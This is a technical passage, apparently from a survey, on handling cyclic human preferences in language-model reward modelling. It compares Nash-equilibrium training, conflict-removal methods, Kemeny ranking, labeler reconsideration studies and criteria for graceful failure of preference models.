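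8 / (β² (T + 1))

The theorem guarantees that this falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps with β = 0.1, and after about 800 million with β = 0.001. Training may be faster than this bound, and the proof covers only policies that can set every probability freely. Still, both this guarantee and the stability condition for IPO get worse as the penalty gets weaker.

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses a simpler update. It samples several responses from the current policy, estimates how often each would beat the others, and changes the policy according to

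new policy(y) ∝ current policy(y) × exp( η × W(y) )

where η sets the size of the step. This is the same formula as repeated IPO when the reference model is always the current policy, which Chen and colleagues prove never settles on a balanced cycle. Near equal thirds in the 80 percent cycle, the distance from the lottery grows by about 1.5 percent per round when η = 1 and doubles when η = 10. The guarantee for SPPO-style methods that Huang and colleagues prove is again for the average policy, with smaller steps in longer runs.

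### Experiments on language models

Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarizing text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8 percent of the time, while pure self-play beat it 48.9 percent of the time. A policy trained only to beat the initial model won 94.3 percent of its comparisons with that model but only 14.8 percent of those with the RLHF policy, so its win rate against one opponent was a poor guide to its win rate against another.

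The researchers say the experiment is not meant to show that Nash methods are better than RLHF, since the policies learned from different kinds of model and they did not tune each method separately. The judge's results contain a cycle, though the margins are so small that they could easily be noise. One version of Nash-MD beat RLHF 50.1 percent of the time, RLHF beat self-play 51.1 percent of the time, and self-play beat that version of Nash-MD 50.1 percent of the time.

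Huang and colleagues trained policies on their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. Their algorithm, Dynamic SPPO, gradually shifts weight from the model's ordinary score to its cyclic term. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. They reported these win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, after three rounds of training with preference models built on Gemma-2B.

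| Preference model and training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with SPPO | 40.9% |
| General Preference Model with SPPO | 42.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic with Dynamic SPPO | 46.8% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the length of responses, Dynamic SPPO reached 44.75 percent, 1.75 points above ordinary SPPO with the same hybrid model. With a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, Dynamic SPPO reached 52.2 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. But with a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SPPO scored higher than Dynamic SPPO after two rounds, by 8.42 to 8.14 on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations.

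The schedule makes it hard to credit the cyclic term for these gains. In the first round, the formula doubles the score difference and multiplies the cyclic term by zero. The cyclic term gets 29 percent of its normal weight in the second round and 42 percent in the third. It therefore never reaches full weight in three rounds, and the extra weight on the score could help by itself. A useful control would apply the same schedule of multipliers to a Bradley-Terry score alone. The cyclic term also contains a hidden score, as the previous section explained.

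GPT models judged all three benchmarks. Huang and colleagues checked these judges against people and against each other, which makes the rankings more credible. But none of the benchmarks selects prompts on which people's preferences are known to be cyclic. As with the RewardBench results, the gains could have causes unrelated to cycles, and here the preference model might also favor the same kinds of responses as the judges.

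### Letting a second response answer the first

In a Nash game, both players choose at the same time. Pásztor and colleagues instead have one policy, the leader, respond first, and a second, the follower, try to improve on that response after seeing it. Without a penalty, the leader should choose the response that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest counter. It gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower always sees what it chose.

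In the uneven cycle with log odds of 2, 1 and 0.6, the leader would choose A, which loses to C 65 percent of the time, because B loses to A 88 percent of the time and C loses to B 73 percent of the time. In the balanced 80 percent cycle, the leader can choose any response, and the follower's reply will beat it 80 percent of the time.

The method makes most sense when a user can ask for another try. Suppose the population consists of three equal groups with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. A user who draws twice from the Nash lottery has a 56 percent chance of seeing their favorite response, and a third draw raises this to 70 percent. If the leader instead picks the first response at random and the follower supplies the rest, the chance is 67 percent after two responses and 100 percent after three, because each reply moves one step around the cycle.

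The researchers first trained a language model with half a billion parameters. They scored the results with a preference model fitted to human ratings rather than with new human judgments. The leader and Nash-MD were almost exactly level, and each beat the starting model just over 70 percent of the time. The follower's responses beat the leader's 60.5 percent of the time.

At eight billion parameters, the follower had a win rate of 44.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.0 percent for the leader. But on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the follower's accuracy was 61.9 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the leader and 67.5 percent for the starting model. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be responsible, since the starting model also got worse when asked to improve an earlier response. Their method can evidently produce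 second drafts that a judge prefers, but improving a draft doesn't require cyclic preferences.

### Moving from response to response

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash approach is too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent when a language model may not face one. They propose repeatedly replacing a response with one that people tend to prefer. From response x, the probability of moving to y is

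P(x → y) ∝ reference(y) × exp( U(x, y) )

where U(x, y) is larger when people prefer y to x more strongly. After many steps, the chance of being at each response stops changing, and those chances become the policy. In a balanced cycle with an even reference model, they are equal thirds, as in the Nash lottery.

If U is a difference between two scores, the starting response has no effect after rescaling, so one step gives exactly the RLHF policy. Otherwise, convergence depends on x*, the largest error left after fitting U as closely as possible with one number for each response in the pair. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the final policy by at most the smaller of x* and 1 − e^(−2x*).

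If U is the log odds, this factor is about 0.08 for a balanced 52 percent cycle, so nearly all the movement is over after two steps. For an 80 percent cycle it is 15/16. Stronger optimization makes the guarantee useless. For example, dividing the log odds by a β of 0.1 raises the factor for the 80 percent cycle to within a trillionth of 1.

Koriyama and Liang also compare the chain with a Nash algorithm when preferences are almost transitive. The first step of both is close to RLHF with each response's average preference over the reference model's responses as the reward. The second step corrects for the part of the preferences that scores miss, and later steps add little. If cycles among real responses are as weak as Xing estimates they are in chatbot votes, the methods in this section may produce very similar policies.

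### Errors in the preference model

The quality of an equilibrium depends on the preferences used to compute it. If every predicted probability is within five percentage points of the truth, the Nash lottery without a penalty will win at least 45 percent of the time against any opponent. But large errors on a few responses can ruin it. If the preference model wrongly predicts that a strange, unlabeled response beats every other response, that response is a Condorcet winner under the predicted preferences, and the lottery will choose it every time.

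False cycles usually do less harm. Suppose the model gets one preference in the invented table wrong and predicts that C beats A 60 percent of the time. Its predictions then form a cycle, and the lottery gives A two thirds of the time and the others one sixth each. The lottery's true worst-case win rate is 0.467, not much below one half. Even so, a third of its responses are needlessly worse than A.

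A KL penalty can make the equilibrium less sensitive to such errors. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a bilinear model, which predicts preferences by combining two lists of features, as the vector models in the previous section do. They measure how far the policy's worst-case result, including the penalty, falls below one half. With a penalty, this shortfall is at most a constant times the squared error in the estimated model, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Without a penalty, the bound is proportional to the error, so halving the error only halves the bound.

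The constant depends on the penalty. For a logistic model with a KL penalty, it is 1.5 when β = 0.1 and about 125 when β = 0.001. The theorem also assumes that the true preferences have the bilinear form and that the right features are already known. Lee and colleagues prove that one simple way of collecting data keeps the total shortfall over T rounds to roughly (ln T)², if the available responses are varied enough. But the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so it is of little use for a language model with thousands of them.

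### Whether a policy should randomize

Pásztor and colleagues point out that random responses may be undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. Someone who asks twice about a drug dose should not get different answers because labelers disagreed about style. Liu and colleagues see more value in mixing responses to questions of opinion, where always giving the most popular one would hide other views. The game's solution depends only on the preference probabilities, so it can be random for either kind of question.

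The guarantee of winning half the time also applies only before the lottery draws a response. In the 80 percent cycle, 80 percent of people would prefer a particular alternative to whichever response the user receives. The lottery protects against an opponent who has to choose before the draw, because that opponent can't know which alternative will be preferred. Language models don't normally face such an opponent, although a rival developer choosing a policy to beat them would come close.

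A lottery may still be fairer. If users fall into three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle, a policy that always gives response A gives one group its first choice, another its second and the remaining group its last. The Nash lottery gives every group its first, second and last choices equally often, but the average rank of the responses people receive is the same under both policies.

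## Ways to repair or report a cycle

A Nash lottery leaves a cycle in place and chooses among its members at random. Developers can also try to remove the cycle before it affects a policy, or report it so that someone can decide what to do. Any method of removing a cycle overrides some of people's answers, and the two main methods override different ones.

### Ties or reversals

A commenter on Kirchner's post compared these methods to two rationality coaches. Suppose someone prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. One coach would tell them to treat the three flavors as equally good, and the other would tell them to reverse one preference and keep the other two. The commenter recommended the first coach to people who dislike breaking cycles arbitrarily and the second to people who think losing preferences is worse.

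The first coach keeps only the transitive part of the Hodge decomposition. This gives a tie only if the cycle is balanced. With the earlier log odds (2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A), it gives the ranking A, C, B. The second coach reverses only the weakest preference, C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

If 100 people label each pair in these proportions, we can count how many of the 300 labels each ranking contradicts.

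| Ranking | Majority preferences reversed | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 103 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 120 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 150 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 150 |

The decomposition's ranking agrees with half the labels, no better than tossing a coin for each pair. But its scores are close together, implying only a 65 percent chance that A beats C and a 55 percent chance that C beats B. The ranking A, B, C comes without scores, so a developer who needs rewards has to make up the gaps between A, B and C.

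Both methods rank A first, so a policy that always gives the top response would give A, although 65 percent of people prefer C to A. The choice of method matters more when the cycle is balanced, as in the 80 percent cycle. There, equal scores leave the policy's mixture of responses unchanged, while reversing one preference creates a winner. Since all three preferences are equally strong, the data provide no basis for choosing which one to reverse.

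### Finding the fewest reversals

With more options, repairing the preferences by removing as few as possible means finding a minimum feedback arc set, a well-known problem in computer science. If an arrow runs from the preferred option in each pair to the other, this is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Removing any one arrow breaks a cycle of three, so the size of the set doesn't determine which arrow to remove.

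Kemeny's rule, from voting theory, also counts how many people hold each preference. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. A Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance from all the votes. The last column of the table does the same calculation with separate labels instead of complete rankings, so A, B, C is the Kemeny ranking. If there is a Condorcet winner, Kemeny's rule always puts it first, because moving it to the top of any other ranking reduces the number of contradicted votes.

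Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always finishes in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of options. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. Some searches avoid checking every ranking, but their worst-case running time still grows very quickly. The problem is hard because one arrow can belong to many cycles, so the best way to break one cycle depends on how the others will be broken. By contrast, computing the decomposition requires only averages if people have compared every pair equally often, and solving a set of linear equations otherwise.

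Tideman's rule adds up the margins by which each option loses and picks the option with the smallest total. It is quick to compute, and Elkind and Shah prove that it approximates Kemeny's rule to within a factor of two. The difficulty of computing Kemeny's rule exactly may not matter much for reward models. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, and a computer can check every ordering of nine responses. The difficulty matters more for a leaderboard with dozens of chatbots.

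A small change in preferences can also reorder a Kemeny ranking. Suppose the log odds are 2 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C and 0.60 for C over A. The ranking overrides the weakest preference, C over A, and is therefore A, B, C. If the log odds for B over C fall to 0.58, that preference becomes the weakest and the ranking becomes C, A, B. C moves from last to first because about one person in a hundred changed their mind about B and C. The scores from the decomposition hardly change, with A staying at 0.47, C close to zero and B near −0.47.

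The best way to repair a cycle depends partly on how labelers make mistakes. If there is a true ranking and every label has the same chance of being wrong, the Kemeny ranking is the most probable one. Bradley-Terry scores fit better if labelers make more mistakes when options are close.

The best choice also depends on how noisy the labels are. Elkind and Shah describe results by Procaccia and colleagues that assume every label is equally reliable. When labels are very accurate, the option most likely to be best comes first in some Kemeny ranking. When they are barely better than coin tosses, it is a Borda winner, which a scalar model also puts first under equal sampling. In the invented table from the first section, A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. With ten labels per pair in those proportions, B is more likely to be best only if each label is right less than about 53.5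 percent of the time. Labels that poor would very rarely split 9 to 1, as they do between B and C, so A is the better choice under this model.

### Removing conflicting labels

In *Taming the Judge*, Liu and colleagues remove cycles while a policy is training. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and an AI judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow, and ties are left out. The method then removes a minimum feedback arc set, found by exhaustive search for groups of up to ten responses and approximated for larger ones. A response's score is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. The training algorithm rescales the scores within the group and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

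Suppose the judge prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D and D to A. The verdict for D over A is the one that conflicts with the rest, because every cycle includes it.

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After removing D over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

The repair has a clear rationale here because dropping one verdict leaves five that agree on the order A, B, C, D. The rationale is much weaker when only three responses form a cycle, because the judge's verdicts don't show how strong each preference is and the method could remove any of the three verdicts. If it removes the verdict for C over A, the scores for A, B and C become 1, 0 and −1. Without the repair, they would all be zero.

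Each response has a single score, so the unrepaired scores already put the responses in a consistent order, with ties. The policy would therefore not receive circular rewards even without the repair. Removing verdicts replaces the ties with different scores.

Liu and colleagues trained two language models on 1,000 user queries and tested them on Arena-Hard, where both started at 49.0.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
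|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the group | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo rating within the group | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Wins minus losses after removing conflicts | 52.7 | 52.3 |

In another test with the larger model and a different judge prompt, training without repair gave 51.2. Removing a random arrow from each cycle gave 51.6, reversing arrows gave 51.0, and removing the smallest possible set of arrows gave 52.7. The researchers conclude that the choice of arrows is critical.

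The evidence for that is weak. Each figure is the highest score reached at any point in two training runs, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. When a group contains a single cycle of three, random removal and minimum removal do the same thing, so the 1.1-point difference between them must come from groups with more complex cycles or from chance. The gain over unrepaired win rates also doesn't follow the judge's cycle rate. It was 0.6 points both with the prompt that produced the most cycles on RewardBench 2 and with the one that produced the fewest.

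If there is no cycle, the method removes nothing, and its scores contain the same information as win rates. A cycle rate of around 5 percent would leave about 95 percent of the training signal unchanged. Cycles may be more common during training, though, because responses from the same policy are probably closer in quality than the test responses. Measuring the cycle rate during training would show whether the repair happens often enough to explain the gain.

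If the removed cycle was real, the policy learns a preference that people don't have. In the 80 percent cycle, deleting C over A teaches the policy to favor A over C, although four people in five prefer C. People who use the cleaned data also can't measure the cyclic part, compute a lottery or discover that the ranking depends on which preference the developers deleted. Developers who repair labels should at least keep the originals.

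### Reporting the uncertainty

Statistical models can allow for mistakes without deleting anything. For example, the hidden-ranking method that Crispino and colleagues applied to the synthesized sounds estimates how probable each ranking is. Suppose one person gives a single circular set of answers about A, B and C, each answer has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake, and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand. The three rankings that contradict only one answer have a probability of 30 percent each, and the other three have 3.3 percent each, so a developer can see that there is no single most probable ranking.

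Elkind and Shah drop the assumption that a ranking exists and let the truth itself be cyclic, for example because people compare options on several qualities. Each pair then has its own true direction, and every label reports it correctly with the same probability, p. The probability that option a truly beats every other option is

P(a beats all) = product over every other option b of 1 / (1 + φ^(n(a,b) − n(b,a)))

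where φ = (1 − p)/p and n(a,b) is the number of labels that favor a over b. A computer can calculate this quickly, because the pairs no longer have to fit into one ranking.

The same model gives the probability that there is no winner. Suppose ten people label each pair, and they prefer A to B by 9 to 1, B to C by 7 to 3, and C to A by 6 to 4. If labels are right 60 percent of the time, A has a 30 percent chance of beating both others, C has 11 percent and B has 3 percent. The remaining 56 percent is the chance that the true preferences form a cycle. If labels are right 80 percent of the time, that chance rises to 94 percent. A is the most probable winner in both cases, but reporting only that would mislead readers, because a cycle is more likely than a win for A.

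These figures depend on a fairly high starting probability of a cycle. With three options, two of the eight possible sets of directions are circular, so the model starts at 25 percent. A developer who thinks cycles are rare should use a lower starting probability.

For larger tables, developers can report how large the cyclic part is compared with what noise alone would produce, and flag the options involved. *Taming the Judge* detects conflicts by looking for groups in which a chain of wins leads from each option to every other. A standard algorithm finds these groups quickly. If every pair has a winner, the groups have a clear order, so the seven-item list used to explain Kirchner's result would be reported as 1, 2, {3, 4, 5}, 6, 7, with no order given among 3, 4 and 5.

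Flagging can exaggerate the problem, however. In the example with 102 options, someone always prefers the higher number, except that they prefer 0 to 101. That one answer puts all 102 options into one group, but the minimum feedback arc set contains only that answer. The set is therefore useful for finding labels to check, even if developers don't delete them.

### Abstaining

A judge or reward model can also decline to choose between options in a cycle. *Taming the Judge* includes a fairly clean test of a related policy, declining to choose when in doubt. Two of its judge prompts list the same criteria, but one tells the judge to find a winner whenever possible and the other tells it to declare a tie whenever it has any doubt.

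| | Decisive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a cycle | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy, counting ties as errors | 82.0% | 76.8% |
| Arena-Hard score, training on win rates | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Arena-Hard score, training on Elo ratings | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Arena-Hard score, training after conflict removal | 51.1 | 52.0 |

The cautious prompt produced fewer cycles and lower accuracy, but all three training methods scored 0.9 to 1.8 points higher with it, about the same as the gain from removing conflicts. The same doubts about peak scores apply, and the cautious judge also abstained on many pairs that weren't in cycles. Still, an accuracy measure that counts every tie as an error may understate the value of a judge that reports a tie when it is uncertain.

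Abstention has a drawback when a system has to act. A policy must give the user some response, so if the reward model abstains, the policy does whatever it would have done anyway. Abstaining is most useful when it passes the decision to someone with more information.

### Asking people to reconsider

Another commenter on Kirchner's post suggested that an AI could point out people's inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them. This would help only if people regard their circular choices as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether they do, with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, who chose between gambles for real money.

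The participants first decided whether they wanted rules to make some choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically have A chosen over C for them. They could decline the rule and make that choice themselves, but 83 percent accepted it. Only 11 percent accepted an opposite rule, which would have picked C over A. They then made 33 choices that the researchers designed to provoke violations, and 43 percent of those who had accepted transitivity violated it at least once.

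Finally, the researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Forty-one of the conflicts were with transitivity.

| Response to the conflict | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% |
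| Made other changes, including ones that left a conflict | 12% |

The opposite rule is a check on whether people were just doing what the screen suggested. In 22 conflicts with that rule, nobody changed their choices to fit it, and people dropped the rule half the time.

The result for transitivity has held up better than some of the others. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data separately for each of the study's six rules. People were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two of them, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (a rule that adding a third option shouldn't change the choice between two others). Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, but it tested only the independence rule. People corrected about 21 percent of their violations,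 compared with 71 percent in the original laboratory data. The new experiment used partly different gambles, so the move online may not explain the whole drop. Even so, developers who hire labelers online shouldn't expect them to fix two thirds of their cycles when asked.

In a separate survey about hypothetical retirement investments, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) showed 596 Cornell students their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the principles tested. These studies are about money, and people may react differently when the options are two pages of text.

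Revisions show that many people want to be consistent, but they are weaker evidence about which consistent ranking is right, because changing any one choice breaks a cycle of three. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people what the rule would have chosen instead, which may have drawn attention to one choice. They warn that they did not design the experiment to compare original and revised choices in detail. A developer could reduce the influence on people's revisions by showing all three responses together, without suggesting which choice to change, and asking for reasons.

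Asking people too often to resolve conflicts may also lead them to leave more unresolved. Across all the rules, people left 31 percent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 percent at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to decline a rule, more of them accepted the rules and so faced more conflicts. In that version, the share left in place rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last.

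Labeling systems often give people no way to reconsider their answers. The listeners in the sound experiment could not return to earlier answers, and Crispino and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to remember those answers as the comparisons accumulate. In most reward-model data, no one person judges all three pairs among the same three responses, so there is no individual cycle to show them.

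### Why a group's cycle survives

Asking people to reconsider can't resolve a cycle like that of the three annotators, who rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each annotator is already consistent, so none of them will find a mistake if the developers show them their own answers.

One annotator could still end the cycle by giving way. If the first switches A and B, B beats both other alternatives. If the second switches B and C, C beats both, and if the third switches C and A, A beats both. The winner depends entirely on who gives way, and that annotator concedes a preference rather than correcting an error.

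Correcting each person's cycle can leave the group's cycle intact. Suppose three people all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each reverses one preference. If the first reverses C over A, the second A over B and the third B over C, their rankings become A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is now consistent, but the majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Matching the response to the cause

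When random noise causes a cycle, the best response is usually to collect more labels on the same pairs. Until those arrive, giving the items nearly equal scores is safer than reversing a preference, because a reversal based on a difference of one or two labels can change which item wins.

Collecting more labels in the same way won't correct errors caused by inattention. In Xing's example, A's advantage might be a fact that labelers would have to look up. Developers could check the fact for them, give them more time, or point out where the responses differ, and then ask again. This would be better than deleting the label that completes the cycle, because the inattentive answer may be among the labels that remain.

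If someone understands the conflict and keeps the same choices, developers have little reason to treat the cycle as an error. Such cases may be rare, since Nielsen and Rehbeck found few people who rejected transitivity outright, though some of those who left a conflict in place may have done so deliberately. If the system needs scores, the developer can give the options in the cycle equal ones, as long as the conflict is also recorded. When the person is also the user, the system can show them the options and let them choose.

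For a group cycle, developers should first look for a missing input, such as whether the person asking is a beginner or an expert. If no such input exists, or using it would be inappropriate, the disagreement is real. People with the authority to settle it then need to know that the cycle exists and choose a rule, such as Kemeny's rule, a lottery or a vote between named alternatives.

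## What graceful failure would require

Every way of handling a cycle gets something wrong, so developers need a standard for acceptable failure. Engineers have one for machines, called graceful degradation. Preference models have no agreed equivalent, but the engineering idea suggests six criteria that developers could test. None of the common ways of handling a cycle meets all six, and some of the criteria conflict.

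### From engineering to preferences

*Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes graceful degradation in networks of computers. As more computers fail, the network loses functions in a controlled way, perhaps keeping only its most critical services. Some networks also stop altogether when the number of working computers falls below a minimum, called a quorum. According to *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023), cars can degrade gracefully by shutting down less important software to keep the more important software running.

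*HiLO* (2026), which covers degradation at the search engine Bing, lists several ways to measure its effects, including service availability and the relevance and stability of search results. Stability is the percentage of repeated queries that get identical responses.

The closest analogy to a reward model comes from *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), which studies controllers whose guarantees depend on assumptions about their surroundings. When the surroundings violate an assumption, the method weakens the assumption and, if necessary, the guarantees. A scalar reward model assumes that every cycle sum is zero, and it can reproduce every preference if that assumption holds. If it fails, a weaker guarantee might still hold, such as a correct ranking of everything outside the cycle. The paper also notes that there is no trivial way to express the quality of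 a specification as a number. The same is true of a failing preference model, so one criterion isn't enough.

| Criterion | A system meets it if |
|---|---|
| Proportional error | it is right when there is no cyclic part, and a small change in the preferences changes its predictions and policy by at most a fixed multiple of that change |
| Containment | preferences within a group of options don't affect how the group ranks against an outside option that has the same win probability against every member |
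| Independence from sampling | its results don't depend on how often people compared each pair, provided that every pair has enough labels |
| Honest confidence | it predicts the right probability for each pair and distinguishes indifference from conflict |
| Limited loss | its policy's worst-case win rate, or its average value to users, stays above a stated floor |
| Visible warning | it alerts the people relying on it when cycle sums are larger than noise would explain |

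Published theorems cover versions of proportional error, containment, independence from sampling and limited loss. For a visible warning, developers could use the certificate of reliability that Jiang and colleagues proposed, the cycle sums that Xing uses as a diagnostic, or a measure of intransitivity that Hamilton and colleagues checked on simulated data. The demand for honest confidence is based on a distinction from Xing, but its pair-by-pair requirement and the combination of these six demands into one standard are proposals, not established definitions.

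### Small cycles and small errors

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, which is its loss beyond that of a model that predicts every preference probability exactly, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that don't distinguish some responses, and agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If A and C have identical features, the model has to predict an even split between them. If all three responses have different features, the embedding loss disappears, but the scores now have to fit the whole cycle.

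For rewards that don't make overconfident predictions, Dong and colleagues prove that

agreement cost ≥ 1/18 × average of [ m × (cycle sum)² ]

Here m is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, and the average is over randomly drawn triples. For the cycle in which each of three responses beats the next 80 percent of the time, this gives at least 0.034 nats. The actual cost of equal scores is 0.128 nats. (It is 0.193 on pairs of different responses, but a third of random draws pair a response with itself and cost nothing.)

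This bound shows that a strong cycle must cause some error in a scalar model's predictions. Graceful failure requires a guarantee that a weak cycle causes only a small error. The one-eighth approximation provides this guarantee for mild preferences, and Dong and colleagues derive an upper bound of a similar form. The predictions therefore get worse in proportion to the strength of the cycle, although a policy trained with a small penalty weight β magnifies the errors.

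In experiments with the datasets Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, agreement cost rose as the researchers used more detailed features, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone don't explain why more detail made the total worse, because a scoring model can always match the simpler model by giving the extra features no weight. The increase probably came from limited data or imperfect training. If coarse features merge two members of a cycle, however, the model lacks the information needed for a warning.

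### A group that overtakes the best option

Suppose people prefer X to each of A, B and C with probability 0.55. Among those three, they prefer A to B with probability 0.95, B to C with probability 0.55 and C to A with probability 0.55. X beats each of the other three, which form a cycle.

| | against X | against A | against B | against C | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
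| A | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | 1.45 |

If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their expected wins, so it puts A above X. The fitted scores are about 0.36 for A, 0.15 for X, −0.05 for C and −0.47 for B. The model predicts that 55 percent of people prefer A to X, but only 45 percent do.

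This is a failure of containment, because A overtakes X only because it beats B so heavily. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) formalizes this criterion for elections. A set of options is a cluster if all its members have the same result against each outside option. Clone consistency requires that when a set is a cluster in every individual vote, merging it into one option leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. If we merged A, B and C, X would beat the merged option by 55 to 45 and rank first.

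The three preferences within the cycle add up to 2.05, slightly more than is possible if everyone has a consistent ranking. But the problem remains if we lower A's probability of beating B to 0.90. Suppose 45 percent of people rank the three A, B, C, another 45 percent rank them C, A, B, and 10 percent rank them B, C, A. Within each group, 55 percent put X above all three and the rest put it below all three. Everyone now has a consistent ranking in which X never falls between A, B and C, but A still has more expected wins than X, 1.80 compared with 1.65.

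The lopsided preference for A over B distorts the ranking more than the cycle does. If the cycle were balanced, A, B and C would each have 1.45 expected wins, and X would rank first. In the original example, A overtakes X only if it beats B more than 75 percent of the time. Removing the cycle by reversing C over A would increase A's lead, because A would then have 1.95 expected wins. Developers who remove cycles from the labels before fitting scores could therefore push X further behind.

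A system can fail at containment and still limit the loss to users, as it would in this case. With β = 0.1 and an even starting mixture, the trained policy would give A 88 percent of the time and X 11 percent. Its worst-case win rate would be 0.46, because people prefer X to A only narrowly.

A Nash lottery always picks X in this example, and Kemeny's rule also ranks X first. Both need accurate preferences as input, and a vector model with only two coordinates can't represent an option that beats a whole cycle.

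### Indifference or conflict

A scalar model can't meet the honest-confidence criterion in a balanced cycle, because its equal scores look the same as indifference.

An ordinary calibration test won't reveal the conflict. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 50 percent chance happen half the time. In a balanced cycle, the model gives each response in a pair a 50 percent chance of winning. If developers randomize the order of the responses, the one listed first will win half the time, so the model will pass the test even though its prediction for every pair is wrong. Its confidence has to be accurate for each pair, not just on average.

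Even accurate win rates for each pair can't show whether two responses are close in value or differ in a way that labelers missed, a distinction that Xing emphasizes. More labels help only if labelers notice at least some of the difference. In Xing's model, the number needed to tell which response is better grows in proportion to

1 / (attention² × difference²)

If labelers pay half as much attention, developers need four times as many labels. If labelers pay none, no number is enough.

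### Agreement that training can override

A reward model should at least keep the preferences that everyone shares, a requirement voting theorists call Pareto optimality. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this requirement and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever the model can produce such a ranking. They assume that the model's scores and each labeler's ranking come from weighted sums of fixed features, and that the data contain complete rankings. Under these assumptions, they prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both requirements.

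Their main example uses three responses, each with two features: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). Most people rank them A, B, C, and the rest rank them C, B, A. The fitted scores rise in equal steps from C to B to A, which requires all the weight to be on the first feature.

Now suppose each response has a near copy, and the copy of C has features (−0.01, 0.02). The first group follows the sum of the two features and the second group prefers less of the first feature, so both prefer the copy to C. But the model still relies almost entirely on the first feature, so it scores the copy slightly lower. C and its copy are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, while the dispute over A, B and C largely determines the weights. That dispute has made the model misrank a pair on which both groups agree, even though the example contains no majority cycle.

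Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether a more flexible model or better data would prevent this. In their setting, the voters are principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, and each principle is a direction in feature space. Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its weights. The polynomial counterexample uses more responses as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model could fit any particular set of responses, so these results apply to models that are small relative to their data.

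Better data can help, but only under demanding conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart, and at least two principles point in different directions. If the distance varies with direction, the guarantee can fail even when the comparisons cover every direction evenly. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling, but they would struggle to cover every direction evenly in a space with thousands of dimensions.

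Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data. The full version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves only the narrower result. Its conference abstract claims more broadly that uniform data recover the guarantees, and Dong and colleagues describe the work as a reweighting method that enforces both axioms.

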